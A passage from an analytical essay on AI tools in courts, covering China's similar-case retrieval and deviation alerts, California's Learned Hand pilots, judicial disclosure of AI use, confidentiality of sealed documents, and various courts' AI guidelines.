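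A program that uses only the totals gives the supplier a 90% chance of keeping the cap, even though the cap was applied in none of the ten cases where the supplier knowingly diverted the goods. A program that always answered "apply the cap" would be right 90% of the time but wrong in every case where the exception mattered. It would also warn a judge who correctly lifted the cap for a deliberate diversion, but not one who wrongly applied it.

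A better program would compare the supply case only with the ten deliberate diversions. But the parties may disagree about whether knowledge is enough or the supplier must also have intended harm. If none of the ten judges considered that question, their results cannot answer it. Yang (2022) makes a related point about Chinese law in *类案适用的司法论证*. A judge who relies on a similar case has to support the analogy with a general rule and answer the objection that the differences matter, and a count of outcomes does neither.

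Legal systems also differ in what they mean by a reliable tool. Lim and Akdemir (2026), in *Same Words, Different Worlds*, argue that common law courts look for accuracy in the individual case, tested by the opposing parties, while Chinese courts prioritize reliability across the system, under central supervision. A program that is right in 90 cases out of 100 looks much better by the second measure.

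### How similar-case retrieval works in China

Chinese law rests mainly on statutes, and past judgments do not generally bind later courts. In July 2020, the Supreme People's Court told judges to search for similar cases in some circumstances. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2020), a judge must search when the legal principles are unclear or unsettled, when a senior judge orders it, or when someone proposes to refer the case to a meeting of specialised judges or the court's adjudication committee. The supply case would probably require a search if courts had not settled what "wilful default" means.

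The judge searches in a fixed order:

1. Guiding cases, which the Supreme People's Court selects and edits.
2. That court's other model cases and its own judgments.
3. Reference cases and judgments from the high court of the province.
4. Judgments of the next court up and of the judge's own court.

A judge who finds a similar case at one level need not search the levels below it. Except for guiding cases, the judge gives preference to cases from the past three years. The results go into a report, with details of the database and search method. Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People's Court's new guidance on similar case search* (2020) notes that the parties and their lawyers cannot see the internal trial report that may contain these results.

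Under the rules, cases are similar if they resemble each other in their basic facts, disputed points or legal issues. This definition is broad, so which cases count as similar in practice depends on the judge's search terms, the software that ranks the results and whoever chose the cases in the database. *A Survey on Law Case Retrieval Technology* (2024) found that most Chinese platforms were at an early stage and lacked stable algorithms that could explain their matches.

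Since 2024, the Supreme People's Court has had more control over the choice of cases through its database of edited cases. Judges must consult it when they search for similar cases, and their use of it counts in their performance evaluations. In *Update on the People's Court Case Database*, Finder reports that it held 4,338 cases after ten months. Several experienced judges told Finder that it was helpful but too small, and one said the summaries left out too many facts. For example, a summary that omitted what a supplier's managers knew could make a deliberate diversion look like a warehouse mistake.

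### What a judge must do to depart

Under the formal rules, judges can easily depart from earlier cases. If a party cites a guiding case, the court must state in its judgment whether it followed the case and why. If a party cites any other case, the judge can respond in the judgment, at the hearing or in some other way. The 2020 rules do not require judges to follow the majority of the similar cases they find.

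Judges often ignore even the duty to respond when a litigant cites a guiding case. In *Rethinking China's Emerging Case Law System*, Xu examined more than 10,000 judgments, mostly from 2019 to 2021. Litigants cited a guiding case in 622 disputes. Courts did not respond to the citation in 524 of these and followed the guiding case in 24. Xu found no appeal court that had expressly overturned a ruling for failing to follow a guiding case, though a few sent cases back because the lower court had not responded to a citation or had not searched for cases. These judgments show pressure on courts to search for cases and respond to citations, but not to follow the guiding cases.

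Readers cannot tell from published judgments how much a search for similar cases influenced the judge, because courts keep the analysis in a closed part of the file and almost never name the cases. One judge openly told litigants that a ruling by the court directly above had "weak, latent binding force".

Guiding Case 15, a commercial case, shows how conformity can develop without any algorithm. The court held three companies liable for each other's debts because they had mixed their staff, business and finances. Some judges now refuse to impose such liability unless staff, business and finances are all mixed, although the court decided only that mixing all three was enough.

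### Deviation alerts

A deviation alert warns that a draft judgment departs from the outcomes of similar cases. There is less evidence about these alerts than about the search rules. The Diplomat (2019) reported that some courts had tried to develop an "abnormal judgment warning". The Jamestown Foundation's *Automation and Digitalization of Justice in China's Smart Court Systems* describes a related system in the city of Yibin. Each court there could choose which kinds of case the software flagged, the warning went to a higher court, and a person then decided what to do. As late as 2024, *从经验理性到数字理性*, by Xiao, Ji and Niu of a Shanghai district court, proposed adding deviation warnings to case-matching platforms, so alerts were evidently not yet standard.

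Luo's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* draws on fieldwork and documents to describe a much stricter regime. Luo reports that court authorities often decide which cases count as similar, some platforms propose corrections to drafts, and judges must justify a deviation to their court's leaders before proceeding. Luo calls the result "a presumption against independent reasoning". Judges in one Jiangsu court said their drafting platform offered "multiple-choice justice". Luo's account is the most direct evidence of pressure on judges, but it does not report how often alerts appear or how often they lead judges to change a ruling.

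Other scholars disagree about whether tighter control is a side effect or the purpose. Stern, Liebman and colleagues (2021), in *Automating Fairness?*, warn that the algorithms are often untested and could diminish judges' authority. Papagianneas and Junius (2023), in *Fairness and justice through automation in China’s smart courts*, answer that critics who treat these effects as accidental overlook the possibility that the reformers intended them. Du (2019), in *Similar Judgments for Similar Cases*, supports their reading by describing the consistency policy as a way to supervise trials.

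In its 2022 opinions, the Supreme People's Court barred AI from replacing the judge's decision. According to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026), the court's president warned in March 2026 that relying on algorithms could compromise fairness.

### A trial system for lending disputes

The most detailed account of such a tool comes from the people who built it. Wei, Kuang and colleagues (2022), in *A full-process intelligent trial system for smart court*, describe software for disputes over bank and private loans, which Zhejiang University, the technology company Alibaba and the provincial high court developed together. Seven courts in Zhejiang had used its assistant, Xiaozhi. A case goes through five stages:

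1. The software extracts details such as the parties, the sum and the signing date. For bank loans, it handles 45 types of document and about 550 kinds of detail.
2. It sorts the evidence and checks whether the items agree with each other.
3. At the hearing, it suggests questions, transcribes the answers and summarises the points in dispute.
4. It predicts whether the court will support, partly support or reject each claim.
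5. It drafts a judgment for the judge to review and confirm.

If the judge's decision deviates from a similar case, the system warns of the risk.

The prediction combines a statistical pattern with legal rules. A neural network, which learned from past lending judgments, gives each possible outcome a score. The program then adjusts the scores using a few rules that its builders wrote in. For example, Chinese courts do not support interest above four times a benchmark loan rate. The network estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether the claim is for interest (*x*₁) and whether the rate is above the limit (*x*₂). The program combines the estimates:

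$$\Gamma = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

If *x*₁ is 1 and *x*₂ is 0.9, the result is 0.9, and the program lowers the score for supporting the claim. If either estimate is close to zero, the rule has no effect. A legally important fact can therefore count against the pattern, but only if someone has written a rule for it. To write such a rule for "wilful default", someone would first have to decide what the words mean.

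In tests on private loan cases, the system identified 92% of the claims that courts had fully supported but only about 70% of those they had rejected. Wei and colleagues point out that people tend to sue when they expect to win, so successful claims dominate the training data. They trained one text generator for supported claims and another for the rest, and used the predicted outcome to choose between them, so that this imbalance would not make the drafting program favour claimants. The same design could show the judge both drafts.

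Wei and colleagues report that when courts used the system, hearings shortened from two or three hours to 20 to 30 minutes, and predictions were 96% accurate. The best score in their experiment was 87%, and they do not explain the difference. If the 96% figure compares predictions with the decisions of judges who had already seen them, some of the agreement may come from judges following the predictions.

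Wei and colleagues say that the data-driven part of the system simulates judges on the principle of "treating like cases alike". That part matches patterns, which comes close to the principle in routine loan cases because the same few facts decide most of them. Wei and colleagues accept that complex cases still depend on a judge's experience.

### The commercial case for consistency

Businesses have good reasons to want such tools. Two manufacturers that buy on the same standard terms should not get different results because one judge is stricter than another. Predictable rulings also make a cap easier to price. According to the Supreme People's Court Monitor's article, the Chinese search rules should make litigation more predictable.

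An alert can also catch mistakes, since an unusual result may mean that the judge has misread an interest rate or missed a recent appeal ruling. Sometimes judges need to know past outcomes. One judge in Xu's study searched for the usual daily compensation for the loss of a lorry, to save the parties the cost of proving it.

These benefits are greatest for standard contracts. Banks use the same loan forms thousands of times, and a consistent reading helps everyone who signs one. A negotiated supply contract may have no close match, in which case the software will return cases with similar wording but a different bargain. Companies also cannot plan around patterns in the Chinese search reports, because the reports are confidential.

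### Lost departures and feedback

Commercial law changes partly because some judges depart from the usual result. The *Henningsen* ruling, Dworkin's example of a court relying on principle, would probably have set off a deviation alert, because a count of earlier rulings would have shown only that it was unusual.

A judge who departs from the pattern may have to write an extra explanation and perhaps defend it to a superior, while a judge who follows it has nothing more to do. Even a conscientious judge with many cases will sometimes decide that a departure they are unsure about is not worth the extra work, and some of those departures would have been right.

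The effect could grow if developers train later models on the resulting judgments. Suppose courts rightly lift the cap in ten cases out of every 100, and alerts lead judges to give up a quarter of those departures each time the developers retrain the model. After *n* rounds, the number left is:

$$d_n = 10 \times (1 - 0.25)^n$$

After three rounds, courts lift the cap in about 4% of cases, even though neither the law nor suppliers' behaviour has changed. The next departure therefore looks even more unusual in the data. The model cannot distinguish judges who agreed with the pattern from those who gave in to it.

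The quarter is an invented figure, and nobody has measured the real one. But the conditions for feedback exist in China. Sprick writes in *AI for China's Courts* that the Supreme People's Court's language model draws on a database of almost 160 million decisions. He also cites an official 2023 report that over 97% of courts used automatic case matching and 98% used generative AI, although a court can have a tool that few of its judges use. The preference for cases from the past three years could speed up this feedback, because AI-assisted judgments would soon fill that period.

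Appeals and new legislation can interrupt the cycle. Developers could also leave AI-assisted judgments out of the training data, but only if courts record which ones they are.

### Discretion flattening

In *The art of judging in the era of AI*, the American judge Karin Schwartz (2026) defines "discretion flattening" as the potential for AI analysis to obscure or narrow the space in which a judge should exercise independent discretion. This related concern does not depend on alerts or on any error by the AI. A judge may fail to notice that the law allows several results, or may know this but become anchored to the one the AI recommends.

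The late report shows how this could happen. Even when a recommendation lists every relevant factor correctly, its result depends on how those factors are weighed, and the law leaves that weighing to the judge.

Schwartz considers the objection that a forceful brief can have the same effect. She answers that people give machines more authority, citing experiments in which people relied more on advice they believed came from an algorithm. A better answer is that a persuasive brief affects one case and the other side replies to it, whereas a system used by every judge in a court can push them all towards exclusion at once. The variety of lawful rulings would then disappear, even though each judgment looks reasonable.

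No study has yet shown that this has happened. In another set of experiments that Schwartz cites, AI improved people's performance when it was right, reduced it when it was wrong, and increased their confidence even when they followed bad advice. Those results concern advice that can be right or wrong, but more than one ruling on a late report can be lawful. The bail studies found that judges often overrode algorithms. In Xu's judgments, courts ignored most of the cases that litigants cited, but the judgments end in 2021, before judges had current language models. The remark about "multiple-choice justice" is the closest to direct evidence, and it comes from one court.

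Researchers could test the idea by giving the late-report file to three large groups of judges, the first without advice, the second with a recommendation to exclude the report, and the third with an equally good recommendation to admit it. If the orders in each advised group varied less than those in the first group and also shifted towards that group's recommendation, the advice would have replaced some of the judges' own weighing. Less variation alone would not prove flattening, since a good list of factors can lead judges to agree for sound reasons.

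### Explaining departures or explaining every decision

Laptev suggested that Russian judges might sometimes have to explain why they differ from a machine, and Luo describes Chinese judges who already have to. This duty affects judges differently from the ordinary duty to give reasons. A judge who must explain every decision has as much to write whether or not the cap applies, but a duty to explain only departures makes the machine's recommendation the default.

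Suppose the judge in the supply case thinks it 55% likely that the diversion was a wilful default. If both rulings take equal work, the judge lifts the cap. Now suppose that lifting it requires a report to the head of the court, which the judge minds a fifth as much as getting the ruling wrong. The judge will then lift the cap only if at least 60% sure, because below that the trouble of reporting outweighs the better chance of being right. At 55%, the judge therefore follows the recommendation to keep the cap, despite finding the arguments for lifting it stronger.

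Courts accept a burden of this kind for precedent. A judge who declines to follow a binding ruling must explain what makes the new case different. But a court with authority over the judge made that ruling and published its reasons, and both parties can argue about what it means. Neither a private AI recommendation nor a count of outcomes has any of these features.

If judges must explain only their departures from a recommendation, a party that loses because the judge followed it also receives the least explanation. If the judge applies the cap as recommended, the manufacturer may learn only that the result matches similar cases.

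The duty is easier to justify where the law sets a measurable test. If software calculates the interest on a loan and the judge awards a different sum, asking for the reason takes little effort and will often reveal a mistake. For a term such as "wilful default", courts could instead require the judge to respond to every alert by explaining which fact or rule makes the earlier cases like or unlike this one, whichever way the judge decides. A judge who applied the cap would then have to address the ten cases in which managers knowingly sold the goods to someone else.

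## The parties' right to know and to answer

The parties have finished arguing by the time a judge explains the ruling in the judgment. If the judge in the supply case relies on a point that came from the AI system and that neither side mentioned, the losing party first learns of it when an appeal is the only way to reply. The right to be heard guards against such surprises. It covers the points that persuade a judge, but mostly not the tools the judge used to find them. Two California courts are testing an AI clerk without having settled the newer question of whether judges should also have to disclose those tools.

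### The right to be heard

Each party must have a fair chance to present its case and to answer whatever may count against it. English lawyers call this a rule of natural justice, while American lawyers treat it as part of due process and European lawyers as part of the right to a fair hearing. The rule exists partly because a party often has information that would change the judge's mind, and partly because a hearing means little to a party that loses on a point nobody raised there.

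English and American judges mostly decide the case that the parties present. In *Al-Medenni v Mars* (2005), the English Court of Appeal reversed a trial judge who had held a company liable for an accident at work on a theory neither side had put forward. In *United States v Sineneng-Smith* (2020), the US Supreme Court unanimously overturned an appeal court that had replaced the defendant's arguments with a constitutional question of its own. The appeal court had let the parties' lawyers file briefs on the new question, so a chance to comment may not be enough when a judge replaces the parties' arguments. But in *Kamen v Kemper Financial Services* (1991), a dispute about an investment fund, the Supreme Court said that once a party has properly raised a claim, judges may apply the correct law to it even if neither side argued for that law.

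French and German courts follow the maxim *iura novit curia*, "the court knows the law". The parties supply the facts and say what they want, and the judge finds the legal rules, including rules that nobody cited. This gives judges more opportunity to surprise the parties, so both countries' procedural codes limit it. Article 16 of the French code requires a judge who raises a new legal ground to invite comments on it first. Section 139 of the German code has a similar rule for points that a party has evidently overlooked or thought unimportant. In *Clinique des Acacias v France* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation because France's highest civil court had rejected appeals by private clinics on a ground of its own without warning them.

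Judges need not reopen the hearing for every case they find afterwards. Under *Stanley Cole v Sheridan* (2003), an English employment case, relying on an authority the parties never saw is unfair only if the authority was central to the decision and the losing party missed a real chance to argue about it. If the AI system in the supply case finds another ruling supporting a rule that both sides accept, the judge can cite it without asking the parties. But if it finds a ruling on a nearly identical clause, the judge should ask them for comments.

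### A statute that neither side cited

Suppose English law governs the supply contract and the AI system suggests that the cap is void under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, which neither side has mentioned. Under that Act, a business that deals on its own standard written terms can limit its liability for breach only if the limit was reasonable when the parties made the contract. If the suggestion is right, the cap does not apply and the meaning of "wilful default" no longer matters.

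The supplier may have several good answers. The parties may have negotiated the clause individually, in which case the supplier was not dealing on its standard terms. The Act also exempts many international supply contracts, and contracts that English law governs only because the parties chose it. If the Act does apply, the court must consider the supplier's resources and whether it could have insured against a larger claim. No one has given evidence about insurance because the parties did not know it would matter. A system with access to every statute would still have no record of who drafted the clause or what insurance was available.

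An English judge could choose not to raise the Act, since the manufacturer's lawyers decided how to argue their case and may have had a reason for omitting it. The judge could also ask both sides whether the Act applies. That question would give the manufacturer an argument worth up to €3.5 million, and some suppliers would see it as taking sides. If the manufacturer took up the argument, it would probably need permission to amend its claim, and the supplier would need time to gather evidence. But the judge cannot strike down the cap under the Act if no one has mentioned the Act before the judgment.

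German law would lead to a different answer. Under section 276 of the civil code, parties cannot agree in advance to exclude liability for intentional breach. A German judge who found that the supplier's managers had knowingly diverted the goods would have to consider that rule even if neither side had cited it, but would first have to tell them so. Software that searches for overlooked statutes is therefore more useful to a German judge than to an English one, and fits better with what the parties expect of the judge.

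In a 2009 case with similar facts, Switzerland's highest court set aside an arbitration award that had rejected a football agent's claim for commission. The arbitrators had applied a statute on employment agencies that neither side had cited. Swiss law usually lets a tribunal apply the law without warning the parties, but the court set the award aside because they could not have foreseen the use of that statute.

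In all these situations the supplier needs to hear about the statute, but not about the AI system that found it. The supplier's answers would be the same if a clerk had found the statute or the judge had remembered it. The right to be heard does not, on its own, oblige a judge to disclose the use of AI.

It also does little about errors that introduce no new point. If a summary omits "except for wilful default", it gives the manufacturer nothing new to answer, even if the manufacturer can see the summary. Such errors may be the more common problem. In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Ho and Martin (2026) describe asking a model to write questions that American appeal judges might put to the lawyers in a case about TikTok. The model divided its questions among the issues in about the same proportions as the briefs did, whereas judges often ask about what the parties avoided. A system that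 mostly works from what the parties wrote will influence a judge more by what it selects and emphasises than by introducing new law.

### The Learned Hand pilots

The superior courts of Los Angeles and Riverside counties, two of California's largest, are testing software that does much of a law clerk's work. It is made by Learned Hand, a company founded by Shlomo Klapper, a former federal law clerk. A judge or court lawyer uploads the case file, and the software organises the record, summarises motions, researches the law and drafts memos and orders. It can also imitate a judge's writing style from samples. LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* reports that the software runs on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

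| | Los Angeles | Riverside |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $314,000 | $10,000 |
| Users | Six judges and their research attorneys | Seven civil and probate attorneys |
| Main tasks | Research, summaries of motions, draft tentative rulings | Research memos, but no tentative rulings |
| Possible expansion | Criminal, family and probate cases | Undecided, though the court has suggested death penalty petitions and parole cases |

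The Los Angeles pilot began in February 2026 and should run into early 2027. KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026) says the court will use the tool mainly on civil motions, such as requests for summary judgment and for approval of class-action settlements. Both are common in business litigation.

It is unclear whether the software has influenced a live case in Los Angeles. KFI AM 640 reports that judges must review and edit any AI draft before it becomes a tentative ruling, which suggests use in live cases. But a court spokesperson said that testing used only motions judges had already decided, and that the court was months or years from adopting such a tool. The contract allows tests on live cases. Neither court would tell CalMatters, the news site whose report LAist republished, whether plaintiffs knew about the tests.

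The courts also have no general duty to tell the parties that a judge used AI. California judges must consider disclosing their use of generative AI, but no rule requires them to disclose it. The two courts' own policies require disclosure only when AI wrote a document entirely. Because judges in the Los Angeles pilot have to edit every draft, a ruling first drafted by Learned Hand might never count as written entirely by AI.

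Tentative rulings give the parties some protection even when they don't know that AI was used. Many California civil judges publish one shortly before the hearing, and the side it goes against can argue against it. If Learned Hand wrote the first draft, that side can still challenge the reasoning before the ruling becomes final. The parties have no such chance to answer a private research memo of the kind that Riverside's attorneys write, although it may affect the judge just as much.

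Learned Hand says that its software links every output to the source in the case file and runs several rounds of verification. One feature, Deep Verify, compares each sentence of a draft order with the sources it cites. Klapper says this lets judges check "where things are coming from". These checks should catch most invented quotations. They are less suited to catching an accurate sentence that leaves out an exception, or an assumption that "wilful default" means the same as "wilful misconduct", since there may be nothing in the file that confirms or contradicts it.

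The company also says it tests for accuracy and bias, but by May 2026 it had published no results. Neither court appears to have published any, although the Los Angeles court says it will evaluate the tool every quarter by the standards it applies to clerks. Quebec's Superior Court has been more open about its own pilot. Its *AI Pilot Project* (2026) summarises usage data and the results of 90 invented test questions and three surveys of the participating judges. Klapper concedes that his software may be biased and argues that its advantage over humans is that people can test it, but this does little for litigants until someone publishes the tests.

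Several critics fear anchoring. The Los Angeles district attorney, Nathan Hochman, points out that a proposed ruling from a human clerk already influences a judge who has not yet formed a view, and he expects the same from AI. A judge outside the pilot, who asked for anonymity, made a similar objection.

*Keep humans on the bench* (Kralik, 2026) makes the fullest case against the tool. John Kralik, who was a judge in the same Los Angeles court for 16 years, rejects the comparison with a law clerk. He could train his research attorneys in his own approach and ignore their work when it was poor, because he did not need "a third bad brief". He asks who would measure the software's impartiality, and worries that one misreading of a precedent could spread through an entire court. He also thinks judges should not use secretly developed programs that litigants cannot use. Lawyers can check a judge's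 research on Westlaw or Lexis, the main legal databases, but Learned Hand sells only to courts.

Some of his argument is against replacing judges, which the company and the court say they do not intend to do. A judge can also ignore a bad AI draft as easily as a bad memo. The objection about access is harder to answer, because if a Learned Hand search missed the leading case on "wilful default", the manufacturer's lawyers could not run the same search to find out why.

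### Whether judges should disclose their use of AI

A judge could disclose only that AI was used, say which system was used for which task, or give the parties the AI-generated text. The arguments for disclosure support some of these options much better than others.

The parties know the file better than anyone, so they are well placed to correct mistakes. If the manufacturer's lawyers saw a summary of the contract without the words "except for wilful default", they would probably notice within minutes. The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator, which parties use by consent, already has them check its summaries. Ho and Martin asked an AI agent to analyse objections to the repeal of some US environmental rules in 88,800 public comments. In 18 minutes it wrote a useful memo with precise citations, but it had retrieved only the first ten results of each search. A judge reading the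 memo could not have seen the gap, but an organisation whose objection was missing might have spotted it at once. To correct such mistakes, the parties need to see the text before the ruling, because a bare statement that AI helped would give them nothing to check.

Disclosure could also help a losing party appeal, because AI text that cites only real cases is otherwise hard to recognize. In the United States, suing the judge is not a realistic alternative. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* reports that a federal court upheld a judge's immunity in such a case. But using AI is not itself an error. The manufacturer would have to show that it led to one, for example because the system got the trial date wrong, and a one-line notice would not include that information.

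The argument that disclosure protects public trust is complicated, because disclosure may itself reduce trust. In 13 experiments published in 2025, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that admitting to using AI at work reduced other people's trust, and that being exposed by someone else reduced it further. None of the experiments involved judges, but if the pattern holds, a judge who disclosed AI use would lose trust that a silent colleague would keep until somebody found out. A disclosure rule that applied to every judge would at least spread that loss evenly.

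Opponents of disclosure appeal to the privacy of deliberation, which is a good reason to keep a judge's prompts private. But disclosing that a named system summarised the expert reports reveals nothing about what the judge thought of the reports, so privacy is a poor reason to withhold it.

Opponents of disclosure also compare AI tools to clerks. The Los Angeles court's spokesman says that research attorneys and clerks have long summarised, researched and drafted for judges without replacing them. Parties do not see those memos, and it would be odd to publish an AI memo that a judge had checked while keeping an identical one by a clerk private. But a clerk's mistake usually affects one judge's cases, while a mistake by an AI system can affect the cases of every judge who uses it. Conflicts of interest are also harder for parties to detect. In a business dispute with OpenAI, a clerk whose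 spouse worked for the company would step aside. The other side would also want to know that the judge's AI research assistant runs partly on an OpenAI model, but it cannot object if nobody has named the product. A court could address both concerns by publishing a list of the AI systems its judges use, without giving notice in every case.

The most practical objection is the risk of endless side disputes. If any mention of AI entitled the loser to demand prompts, drafts and model versions, the supply case could turn into a second trial about software. Notices would also become meaningless if judges had to report every spelling check. A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems by requiring the judge to describe briefly any AI work that could have shaped the result. A party would get further details only by identifying a specific sign of error. Where AI has summarised the evidence,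 the judge could send the summary to both sides before the hearing, as many judges already do with a list of issues.

### A tax judge's disclosure in VP Evans v HMRC

Such a description can be short, as the British judge Christopher McNall showed when he explained in eight paragraphs that he had used AI. The explanation is a postscript to the First-tier Tribunal's decision in *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), which concerned 11 tax appeals over offshore trusts, with about £15 million at stake. The taxpayers wanted five categories of documents from HMRC, the tax authority. McNall ordered a further search for two, narrowed two others and refused the last. In *Use of AI in the Tribunal*, McGurk (2025) calls the decision unremarkable except for the postscript.

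The judge named the tool as Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which judges can use through their own secure platform. He used it mainly to summarise the documents, treated the summaries as first drafts and satisfied himself that they were accurate. He did not use it for legal research. He thought the application suited AI because he was deciding it on paper, without witnesses, and nobody's honesty was in question. He wrote that the weighing of the arguments "has been entirely mine". He also noted that judges are not generally obliged to describe their preparatory work.

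Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling* describes this as apparently the first published UK decision of its kind. The headline goes further than McNall, who mentioned summaries but not drafting, although the word "principally" leaves some room for other uses.

The postscript is a good model for disclosing tasks and limits, because it reveals nothing private about the judge's deliberations and gives an appeal court a clear statement to hold him to. However, the parties learned of the AI only when they received the decision, and they never saw the summaries. That probably mattered little here, because he had only five written submissions to summarise and the decision sets out each side's position, so the parties could spot a misunderstanding. They could not check a summary that way in a trial with thousands of pages of evidence. The ruling was also discretionary, and he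 deliberately took a middle course between the two sides. A summary that stressed one side's complaints could change where he saw the middle, and an appeal court would be reluctant to interfere.

In the supply case, a fuller version might name the system that summarised the expert reports and state that both sides corrected the summaries before trial. It could add that the judge read the contract and the supplier's emails in full, and heard argument on the Unfair Contract Terms Act after it first appeared in the system's output.

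### Trade secrets and sealed documents

A postscript cannot protect a company whose trade secrets the judge has already uploaded. Commercial case files contain a lot of information that competitors would like to have. In the supply case, this includes the manufacturer's production costs and the price the other customer paid for the diverted goods. Courts often seal such documents or restrict them to named people, sometimes to a party's outside lawyers but not its managers. A judge who pastes a sealed exhibit into a public chatbot sends a copy to the company that runs the chatbot, which is not authorized to see it.

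Ho and Martin explain that even if a judge switches off the setting that lets a provider train on their data, the provider may still keep the material to check for abuse or personalise the account, and may change its terms later. If the provider is itself a litigant, it could in principle study the judge's prompts and adjust its strategy, an advantage its opponent would not have. Ho and Martin want courts to negotiate contracts that forbid training and retention, limit which staff can see prompts, and require notice of security incidents. Even with such contracts, they would have courts start with public records only.

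A court can keep more control by running a model on its own computers. South Korea's Supreme Court is building one for more than $7 million. Ho and Martin doubt that American courts have the technical staff to do this. A court that did would have to rely on smaller, open models instead of the leading commercial ones. Tools that combine several companies' models need particular care, because each company that processes a filing might keep a copy unless its contract forbids it.

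In the EU and the United States, the law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Uploading the secret to an AI system under a strict contract should not destroy that protection, but a supplier can ask for such a contract, or ask the judge to leave out its price list, only if it knows about the upload beforehand. Commercial judges already hold early hearings on who may see which documents, and the resulting order could name the approved AI systems along with the approved people.

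Confidentiality can also conflict with letting the parties correct an AI summary. Suppose the supplier's contract with the other customer is sealed, and the summary states that the supplier earned 30% more by diverting the goods. The manufacturer's managers would not be allowed to read that sentence, although it bears directly on whether the default was wilful. The judge would have to send the full summary to the outside lawyers and a redacted one to the managers. Redaction is difficult when a model has combined open and sealed facts in the same paragraph, and the sealed facts could end up in a public judgment. A judge can reduce the risk by having the system summarise the sealed documents separately and mark every sentence that draws on them.

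## What court rules allow

Under guidelines that Quebec's courts adopted in August 2026, a commercial judge should not give sealed documents to an AI system or ask one to shorten a draft judgment. In London, a judge may use an approved tool on a draft. American federal judges mostly follow their local district's policy. Almost every court that has issued rules agrees that a human must decide the case, but they disagree about how closely AI may be involved in the decision. They have hardly any separate rules for business disputes.

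### Rules that keep AI out of the reasoning

The Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* cover every level of the province's courts, including the Commercial Division. They advise judges not to use generative AI to reason about the law, weigh evidence, decide the outcome or write any of the analysis in a judgment. Judges also should not use it to look up outside information that could affect the ruling unless the parties have had a chance to debate it. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI* reports that a Dutch judge asked ChatGPT about the average price of electricity and the lifespan of solar panels, which the Québec guidelines would rule out.

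Quebec judges may still use AI to translate or correct texts other than draft judgments, put facts they have already picked out into date order, summarise a document in purely descriptive terms and find a passage in it. They must check everything against the source and enter no confidential or identifiable data. In a commercial case, this second condition means they can enter very little. The contract, the emails and the expert reports in the supply case, for example, all name companies or prices.

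Some of this strictness may be temporary. The four courts explain that their judges do not yet have a secure, officially approved AI tool, and they promise to review the guidelines as that changes. *Quebec Superior Court launches AI pilot project* (Millán, 2025) reports that in October 2025 the Superior Court had already begun a closed pilot in which some 20 judges could use AI for research, translations and draft judgments, but not for deciding or deliberating. A secure tool would remove the main reason for keeping drafts away from AI, but not the objection to AI reasoning, which rests on the courts' view that judging is an exclusively human act.

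New South Wales is about as strict. Its chief justice issued guidelines for all the state's courts in November 2024, and UNSW's *GenAI use in litigation* (2026) still lists them. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's summary says judges may not use generative AI to formulate reasons or to assess evidence beforehand, and may not submit any part of a draft judgment to it, even for proofreading. Australia's highest court has been less strict about editing. Its chief justice, Stephen Gageler, announced plans for a 2025 pilot of closed AI programs to edit judgments, on the basis that the tool would improve existing text rather than write it.

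In 2024 the Supreme Court of Victoria stated that it did not use AI to make decisions or to "develop or prepare reasons for decision". *The Use of Artificial Intelligence by Judicial Officers* (2026) replaced that statement in May. It bars generative AI from "judicial decision-making" but allows it for finding case materials, summaries, chronologies, proofreading and help with legal research. Judges may use only court-approved tools for anything to do with a case.

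The new guidelines omit the sentence about preparing reasons. They describe giving reasons as something judges do in exercising their own judgment, which suggests that AI should not write them, but they do not expressly ban it. The omission may be deliberate, because the court had told the Law Reform Commission that the old statement might need revisiting as the technology developed. The court did not adopt the commission's proposed wording that judges must "turn their minds" to the evidence and submissions, which the commission intended to stop AI from drafting whole judgments.

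### Rules that allow analysis as non-binding help

*Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), from the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ), would let AI suggest relevant case law, map the points on which the parties disagree and propose drafts. CEPEJ says courts should introduce these uses in phases, starting with administrative work and then routine documents. Proposed drafts would come last, and only in highly standardised procedures with settled precedents. CEPEJ also says that decision-making and legal reasoning must stay with the judge, and that courts should not entrust AI with cases that need a new interpretation of the law. AI could therefore help to calculate interest on the manufacturer's claim, but not to settle what "wilful default" means if no court has decided the point.

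Under the guidelines, AI output never binds a judge, who may refuse to receive suggestions and need not explain a departure from them. Luo describes the opposite rule in some Chinese courts, where judges must explain such departures. CEPEJ also wants developers to avoid making these systems as persuasive as possible, because a judge may give way to a well-argued text for the wrong reasons.

Some of CEPEJ's advice is hard to reconcile with the rest. CEPEJ says that judges should not have to switch the system on, because procedural law should determine when it runs, but also that nobody may make its use mandatory. Perhaps the system is meant to run by default unless a judge opts out, but then the judge could see its recommendation before the file, and that order carries the greatest risk of anchoring. CEPEJ also wants courts to use only models that reveal their internal decision-making. Read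 literally, this requirement would ban the systems that the guidelines are meant to regulate, because today's language models can generate an explanation, but nobody can be sure that it describes how they reached the answer.

Most European courts are far from the last phase. CEPEJ surveyed 43 countries in October 2025. Of the 33 that replied, 46% reported generative AI in their courts. They mentioned summaries and editing most often, and none mentioned numerical estimates of outcomes.

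China's top court also adopted a principle of "assistive" AI use in its December 2022 opinions, and its president, Zhang Jun, restated it to the national legislature in March 2026. Caixin reports his view that only judges can bear judicial responsibility and that development of AI trial systems should be steady and prudent. Under this policy, Shenzhen's courts use a system that drafts the reasons for a ruling after the judge has decided the outcome. Quebec's judges could accept the same principle but would still refuse to let a machine draft the reasons. The principle makes the judge responsible for the ruling but doesn't specify how much of the work AI may do.

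### England and the US federal courts

Until recently, England left most decisions about using AI to individual judges. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) lists summaries, presentations and administrative work as tasks for which AI may be useful. It does not recommend AI for legal research that the judge cannot verify independently, or for legal analysis, because public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". Judges must read the underlying documents and are personally responsible for whatever appears in their name.

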